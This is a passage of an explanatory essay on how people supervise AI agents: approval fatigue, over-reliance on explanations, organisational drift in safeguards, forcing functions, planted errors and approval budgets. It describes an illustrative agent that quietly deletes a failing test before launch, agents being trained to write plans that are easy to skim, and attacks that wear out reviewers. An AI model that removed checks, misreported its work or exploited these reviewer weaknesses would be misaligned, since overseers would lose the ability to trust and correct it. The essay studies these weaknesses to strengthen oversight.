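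Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secrets, using the internet and running destructive commands, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So developers who review the finished code carefully may still approve the agent's actions without checking them closely. Code review can miss the harm those actions do, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

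Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Hearing about these problems probably didn't make people careless. Those who approve actions more freely may see more go wrong, or they may work in places where lax approval and such problems are both common.

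Even someone who reads every approval request may learn little from them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval requests in commercial products show a single line with the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the request doesn't show the script's contents. If the hotel agent had put the deletion in a script called "prepare_tests", the employee could have read the request carefully and still approved it.

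The same paper examined 290 reports about how agents handle files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. Automatic approval therefore plays a part in real problems, but these figures don't measure how risky it is, because people don't file reports about the sessions in which it worked.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested ways to supervise a simulated agent that took actions beyond what the user had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 people supervised a simulated day of the agent's work. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on a model to review them, and some wrote standing rules in advance. The standing rules blocked the least overreach, although participants had set most of them to "ask". Individual approval therefore gave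 more protection than standing rules, but most of the overreach in the experiment had a person's explicit approval.

### Do interruptions make up for fewer approvals?

No longer approving each action may be part of a better way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

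This is plausible, because someone who approves every action can stop one by refusing the request, and so has little need to interrupt. It also makes sense to spend attention on the few moments that matter. Among people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, so the habit seems common.

The Decoder, however, read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and an increase of four percentage points can support either description. Claude Code requires manual approval until a user changes the setting, so some of the shift may only reflect users getting round to changing it. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more correction. And people who dislike an agent may quit long before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the data.

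Anthropic also can't say whether the interruptions came at the right moments. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons for stepping in: the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a bad approach (54%) or was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Interruptions seem to be good at keeping an agent on course, but they would be less likely to stop a single bad action, such as the deletion at entry 640, in the middle of an otherwise sensible job.

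Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom compensated in other ways. These developers were more likely to approve actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards such as restricted access. The study did not measure when developers interrupted their agents, so its results don't refute Anthropic's account. But the results make it hard to assume that a person who stops approving actions has started supervising in a better way.

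People also seem to supervise agents least on the most complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for complex ones. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### The explanation attached to the work

A reviewer who opens the agent's changes instead of taking shortcuts will usually find an explanation attached. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. The same effect may explain why green ticks made people in the Magentic-UI study more confident when they had missed an error.

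People over-rely on AI agents partly because they judge explanations by features that are easy to see. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied trivia players who received answers and explanations from AI agents. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or echoed the wording of the question. The coherence of the reasoning and how well it reflected an understanding of the question were better signs of whether the answer was right. Explanations could still help. Players abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question.

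Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how this could affect code review at an AI company. The reviewer receives the agent's changes together with its reasons for them. Having read the reasons before or alongside the code, the reviewer tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of asking whether it should. Carlucci and colleagues argue that giving reviewers more time wouldn't solve this, because what people read first influences even careful people. At the hotel, a careful colleague might verify the note's claim that the agent had deleted exactly one test without asking what the test was for.

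### Drift across an organisation

The shortcuts described so far were made by individuals. Carlucci and colleagues examine what happens when a whole company makes many such choices. They modelled an imaginary AI developer from real developers' published documents, and applied safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of these, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find ways in which ordinary variation in connected activities can add up to a dangerous state without any part failing.

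They call one such pattern correlated control drift. Over weeks and months, people make adjustments that each seem reasonable:

- They grant exceptions to permission rules, and the exceptions accumulate.
- They remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real.
- They leave the review requirements alone while the number of changes to review grows.
- They upgrade the model but don't update the instructions it works under.

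When a company has four safeguards, the wish to get more done, tiredness with alerts and growing trust in the agent weaken all four together. Each safeguard then becomes less likely to catch a problem that another misses.

Removing a monitoring rule because it has caught nothing is like the hotel manager's decision in March. A rule for detecting something that happens once every two years will most likely look useless after its first 12 months. Fixed review capacity can also reduce checking, without anyone deciding to. According to Help Net Security, people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. If the number of sessions doubles and they still review thirty summaries, the share they check falls by half.

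Two other patterns make past experience a poor guide. When a company replaces the model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors are still tuned to the old model. An operator's trust can probably be out of date in the same way, since a standing permission granted after months of good work by one model may stay in place for its replacement. The second pattern is gradual, as agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation that agents and reviewers use to decide what is normal. If an agent often leaves out tests for simultaneous requests, a reviewer may eventually stop expecting them.

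Permissions are also easier to grant than to withdraw. In the published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found one named role that could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but none that could reduce it. They also couldn't find who was responsible for updating the rules on access and allowed commands. Companies may have such people without saying so. A smaller organisation like the hotel could easily have nobody, because employees ask for the permissions they need, but no one has a pressing reason to ask for a permission to be removed.

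Carlucci and colleagues haven't observed any of this drift. They worked from descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, and they say confirming the patterns would take data that only developers have, such as the number and age of permission exceptions. Their analysis also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately exploits weak spots. Their list of things to look for is fairly convincing, because a sensible manager might take every step in it.

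### How researchers measure reliance

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether people rely on an agent too much. Suppose two operators each review 100 proposals, ten of which are bad, and each accepts 90. The first rejects the ten bad ones, while the second accepts those and rejects ten good ones. They have the same approval rate and might report the same trust in the agent, but only the first relies on it appropriately.

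Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this difference. Most used a design with three steps. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI system's advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

- Over-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person switched to the wrong answer.
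- Under-reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person didn't take the advice.

Ideally, the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are both zero. Researchers need to measure both, because an intervention that makes people more suspicious can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. However, studies don't always define these rates the same way. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of what appropriate reliance is and a variety of measures, which makes results difficult to compare. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

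This design works for a doctor who has formed an opinion before seeing a computer's diagnosis, but not for the hotel employee, who never tried to move the booking service and so had no first answer to compare with the agent's. To measure reliance on an agent's work, researchers would have to know which jobs contain errors, then count how many faulty jobs people accept and how many good ones they reject or redo.

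Organisations can look for indirect signs in the meantime. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people spend no more time on complicated tasks than on simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes are high. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, since reviewers get faster as they get better. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to look good on the measures.

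### Trusting an agent too little

People also ignore good advice. Gor and colleagues ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two agents' answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

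The teams tended to err on the side of caution. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, while agents misled them into giving up a right answer 1.7% of the time. The teams did worst when one agent agreed with their wrong answer and the other gave the correct one. In those cases, they failed to take the correct answer 64.5% of the time, so using a second agent mainly for reassurance risks reinforcing a mistake.

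The 1.7% probably understates how common over-reliance was. Gor and colleagues describe it as a share of all the cases in which the team started with the right answer, including those where the agents were also right and so could not have misled the team. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10% of the time.

The tournament also included a decision closer to granting a standing permission. On other questions, an agent could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Players could mute an agent they no longer trusted. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment and only 18% came too early, so players more often trusted these agents for too long. However, the early decisions were further from the best moment, so they lost teams more questions and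 could deprive a team of a useful agent for half a round.

Gor and colleagues' results suggest that people can handle advice quite well when they know the subject, commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and learn the correct answer soon afterwards, none of which was true of the hotel employee.

Anthropic argues that people also under-use coding agents. It says models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells the product and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it may well be right that some of the caution is unnecessary. If an agent's work is easy to test and undo, an operator who approves every step loses time and gains little. The same operator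 may still be right to be cautious about deletions, which can be hard to undo.

### Does the damage last?

Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest claim about the long-term effects, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare moments when they have to step in. An employee who has supervised three server moves without doing one may no longer know what a healthy test run looks like.

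There is also a risk specific to AI, because developers may use people's approvals as a sign of success when training models. Tired operators approve fluent, confident plans more readily, so training could reward agents for writing plans that are easy to skim. Operators would then examine the plans even less closely, making their approvals a still worse guide for training. Developers could cause this unintentionally, just by treating an approval as evidence that the work was good.

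People can learn how far to trust an agent, as they did with search engines. When the two agents disagreed, the trivia players went from choosing the right one 27% of the time to 75%. But they could see within seconds whether an answer had scored, and most operators have to wait much longer to learn that they approved something bad. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that people can adapt fast enough to agents that keep changing. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan already under way.

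*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiments. Its evidence that skills fade comes from earlier automation, people's accounts of their own work with AI, and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity during a task doesn't show that a person has lost an ability.

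The other evidence doesn't fill this gap. Gor and colleagues' sessions lasted about two hours. Wu and colleagues and Salerno and colleagues each surveyed people once, so a developer who reports becoming less careful is relying on memory. Anthropic's data on experienced users cover only a few months, and they record approvals and interruptions but not which errors got through. It is fairly clear that many people approve agents' actions without looking closely, and they probably do so more as they get used to an agent. Whether they also become worse at finding errors when they do look is still unknown. To find out, researchers would have to give the same operators jobs with known errors at the start and end of a year, and compare them with people who had spent that year doing the work themselves.

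## What keeps human checking effective?

Organisations can change the conditions in which people check agents, whatever supervising agents does to people's skills in the long run. Some evidence supports several measures, but most of it comes from people using systems that advise them on one decision at a time, which is a different job from supervising an agent.

### Judging before looking

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think before they can accept a system's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist may interrupt a hasty decision. The added step is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

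In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly for three out of four meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, which they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The analysis covered 199 people.

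| | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. It made no difference to the overall share of right answers. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing, so forcing may have led them to reject some good advice. That could still be worthwhile for an operator if approving a bad action does more harm than refusing a good one. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

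Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged three invented defendants from witness statements. In one case, a supposed AI system gave the wrong verdict. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the verdict first. Both groups then had to confirm or change the AI's verdict. Only 43% of the first group's final answers were right, compared with 34% of the second group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and more cases, also found no clear difference once both groups had seen the wrong advice.

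The wrong advice mostly made these people unsure, and few switched sides. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up with the AI's wrong verdict and 32 with the right one. The other 32 must have chosen "medium" probability of guilt, the only other option. An operator deciding whether to launch a booking service has no medium option, but can ask someone else. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should examine disagreements between the person and the system. The software would then have to save the person's first judgement, since many people will abandon it.

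Forcing also helped less than expected when people wrote text with AI. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied 34 people who prepared answers to questions from a company's staff. Forcing steps, such as writing one's own answer first, improved the text overall but didn't significantly reduce the damage from statements the AI had made up. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's answer at the end, even when the two conflicted.

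Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to agent work, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained an error. One group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

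According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. But people who got those questions did significantly better only than the "what if" group, not than people who got no prompt. A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, found lower accuracy with the assumptions questions than with no prompt. That analysis also reversed the paper's finding about which tasks were harder, so it may contain a coding mistake. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, though it didn't lead to the highest accuracy.

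These results are only weak support for adding a quiz to every agent. None of the experiments involved an agent that used tools, and an operator usually has no answer of their own to commit to. But the operator can commit to a standard before opening the agent's report. The hotel employee, for example, could write down "212 tests run, 212 pass, none deleted" in less than a minute. This might prevent the employee from lowering the standard afterwards, as the person who settled for five of the six tuna recipes did.

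### Making it cheap to check

The alternative to forcing people to put more effort into checking is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, often without realizing it, and accept the AI's answer if checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

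For an operator, a simple version of this account is that a check is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the job contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of the check. For the hotel's 1,000 monthly jobs, with *q* at 2% and *d* at 60%, a ten-minute check is worthwhile only if an error costs more than the 14 hours of work calculated earlier. If the same check took ten seconds, an error would need to cost only 14 minutes.

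Vasconcelos et al. tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference on small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the AI for the largest mazes, which were hard to solve by hand. A second study gave people the route in words ("left, up, right"), which was no better than giving no explanation. In a third, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that people will reject a bad answer if the error is obvious enough.

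An agent's log is like the route in words, because it contains the error but takes a lot of work to follow. To get something like the blue line, the hotel would need a program that can recognise an error. This is easy in a maze, where crossing a wall is always wrong, but most of an agent's work doesn't have such clear rules. A program could still check a few things, such as the number of tests, whether a total matches an invoice, or whether any files on a protected list have changed.

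In the Magentic-UI experiment, people could read a green tick in a moment but still had to open the evidence to verify it, which may be why they caught no more errors. That small experiment is the closest there is to a test of this measure on agents, so the encouraging results still come from mazes. The main drawback is that somebody has to write the checks before the job starts. People may also look less carefully at anything the checks don't cover.

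### Explaining before and after the task

An explanation is of little use to an operator who has no time to take it in. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, consider a US Air Force system that recommends ways to stop small drones. The system can sometimes act without waiting for a person, which confuses operators who don't know when it is allowed to. Explaining this during an attack would distract them from the attack.

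They propose spreading explanations over four stages:

1. In training, operators learn what the system is for and how it was designed to behave.
2. In a briefing before each mission, they learn how it will approach the task in the current conditions.
3. During the mission, the display adds only essential clarifications.
4. Afterwards, operators go back over the system's decisions and correct their idea of how it works.

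Barber and colleagues propose this approach and outline an experiment that could test it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already oversaw their agents mostly before and after a run. This shows that the approach is practical, but it doesn't show how many errors it catches.

Human checks should be easier to time well with an agent that works for hours than with an incoming drone. Before the server move, the hotel employee could ask what the agent will do if a test fails. After the move, the employee could review everything the agent deleted, using the log instead of the agent's explanation. This review has to happen before the launch, because after the first double booking it would only explain what went wrong. Reviewing the log would also give the employee some feedback on when the agent can be trusted.

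### Planting known errors

The hotel manager in the previous section couldn't tell whether a drop in reported errors meant a better agent or a less careful employee. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing this by planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether the person catches them.

Suppose the hotel plants 20 errors among the 1,000 jobs its employee checks each month. In January the employee finds 12 of the planted errors and 12 real ones. That means the employee is catching about 60% of errors, and the agent probably made about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6). Later the employee starts to skim, and finds six planted errors and six real ones. The catch rate has fallen to 30%, but the estimate of the agent's errors is still 20 (6 ÷ 0.3), so the manager can see that fewer real errors were found because the checking has got worse.

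These estimates are rough. If the employee finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and the agent could have made between 15 and 33 real errors. Combining several months would narrow the range. The method also assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the hotel plants only misspelt room names, it won't learn how well its employee notices missing tests.

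Planted errors could also help people stay alert by giving them something to find. Airport security uses the method for both purposes. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons. In the earlier example of a million monitored sessions, a reviewer who read 48 alerts a day would see a real violation about once every two and a half days. With two planted violations added each day, the reviewer would see violations six times as often and spend about 4% of their time on the planted ones. The planted violations would also quickly expose a reviewer who dismissed every alert.

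Airport screening is an imperfect model for supervising agents. Screeners know roughly what a weapon looks like, but an agent can go wrong in ways nobody has thought of. An image of a gun can't hurt anyone, but a planted software error could reach customers if the reviewer missed it, so the hotel would have to plant errors in a copy of the work or have a program remove them after the review.

Planting errors is an established way to measure how well people check AI systems, and Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues did this with their faulty plans. It is much less certain that planted errors would keep operators alert over months of supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues offer no experiment on this. They also suggest rotating people between work with and without AI, and not letting anyone approve output they stand to benefit from. Rotation could help the hotel employee stay familiar with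 server moves, but the hotel would have to pay for some work the agent could have done.

### Asking for approval less often

More approval requests can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because the reviewer gets tired and starts approving everything. The paper treats the reviewer's attention as a limited budget. Its results come from modelling and have not been tested by observing human reviewers.

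In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and the guard sends the most suspicious of the 500 to a person.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Harmful actions among them | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
| 500 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |

The best number of requests lies between the extremes and depends on how well the guard can pick out harmful actions and how quickly the reviewer tires. A company could measure both.

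According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person for a simple confirmation or return control to a person who needs to change something. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

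The content of each request matters too. Salerno and colleagues recommend that it show whether the action can be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined reports on agents' file handling and found 31 that involved requests that gave the user too little information.

However, checking each action for irreversibility isn't enough. The hotel agent's deletion would be easy to undo, so a system that asked only about irreversible actions would have let it through. Launching the service is the consequential step, but the request "Start booking service?" would look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out more generally that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A better request would be "Launch with 211 of the original 212 tests. Removed: double-booking test." A program could compile this from the log.

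*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found an advantage for individual approval over standing rules. But the simulated day had only 18 actions and the whole study took about 15 minutes, so participants had little time to get tired. Approving each action may work badly at 500 actions a day, so the result doesn't necessarily count against asking less often.

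Selective approval also gives attackers a reason to make harmful actions look routine, because actions that the guard classifies as routine never reach a person. The Singapore report cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or give them harmless-looking summaries. The hotel would still need to review a sample of the actions that didn't trigger an approval request.

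### One person and six agents

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework of five conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields wrote it after a seminar in 2025. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the person must be able to act and have a workable action to take.

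The framework's own examples are hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It can also be applied to the increasingly familiar case of one person approving the actions of several agents. Suppose the hotel employee supervises six agents, and each requests approval every two minutes. The employee then receives 180 requests an hour, or one every 20 seconds.

| Condition | What happens with six agents | Met? |
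|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Each request shows one command, but not what a script contains or what the other agents are doing | Mostly not |
| The person notices it | The employee has 20 seconds per request, and most requests are harmless and look alike | No |
| The person interprets it correctly | The employee must remember which job the command belongs to, and may not know the technology | Rarely |
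| The person is able to act | The employee has the authority to refuse, but may lack the expertise and a clear picture of each job | Partly |
| A workable action exists | Refusing takes one click, but can leave a job half finished and doesn't undo earlier steps | For single actions |

The arrangement is weakest at helping the employee notice problems. If reviewing a request properly takes two minutes, the employee can do so for only a sixth of them. In the Magentic-UI study, people had trouble with only three tasks at once and far fewer requests. The arrangement is strongest in giving the employee authority and a button for refusing requests. These are also the easiest parts for a manager or an auditor to see, which helps explain why the arrangement can look sound on paper.

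The hotel could fix some of this. If each agent asked only about consequential actions, perhaps twice an hour, the employee would have five minutes per request. A program could add a list of affected files to each request. But the employee might still not see that one agent's change breaks another's work, because each request could look fine by itself. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact, and point to limits built in before deployment. They also describe slower oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and then change the system. The hotel could remove the agents' permission to delete tests and have someone review all six agents' logs together once a week.

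### Does review only give someone to blame?

A sceptic could accept all of these fixes and still object that people will never keep up with agents, and that companies keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic, and that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. Agudo and colleagues add that people get the blame when an automated system fails, while the algorithm gets the credit when it succeeds. A good log could make this worse by recording exactly when the hotel employee clicked "approve".

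The objection is right about the employee with six agents and 180 requests an hour. But people can have a useful say in what agents do without keeping pace with every action. They can set limits beforehand, decide on the few steps that matter most, and check a sample of the rest. If an agent works ten times as fast, it will produce ten times as many log entries, but important steps such as moving the hotel's booking service won't necessarily come up ten times as often.

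The best reply to the point about blame is to use the five conditions to decide who is responsible. If the employee had 20 seconds and saw only the name of a script, whoever designed the review process is responsible for the failure. Planted errors can provide evidence that the process is at fault. If a company knows that its reviewers catch only four of every 20 planted errors, it can't reasonably present their review as a safeguard or blame the reviewer who misses the next real error.

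This reply depends on somebody measuring the catch rate, and a company that benefits from having a scapegoat has little reason to do so. Regulators and customers could ask for it, though Gaube and colleagues note that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements. In some jobs, harm follows within seconds of the action, too quickly for even a well-rested reviewer with good information to prevent it. The organisation then has to restrict what the agent can do or not use it for that job.
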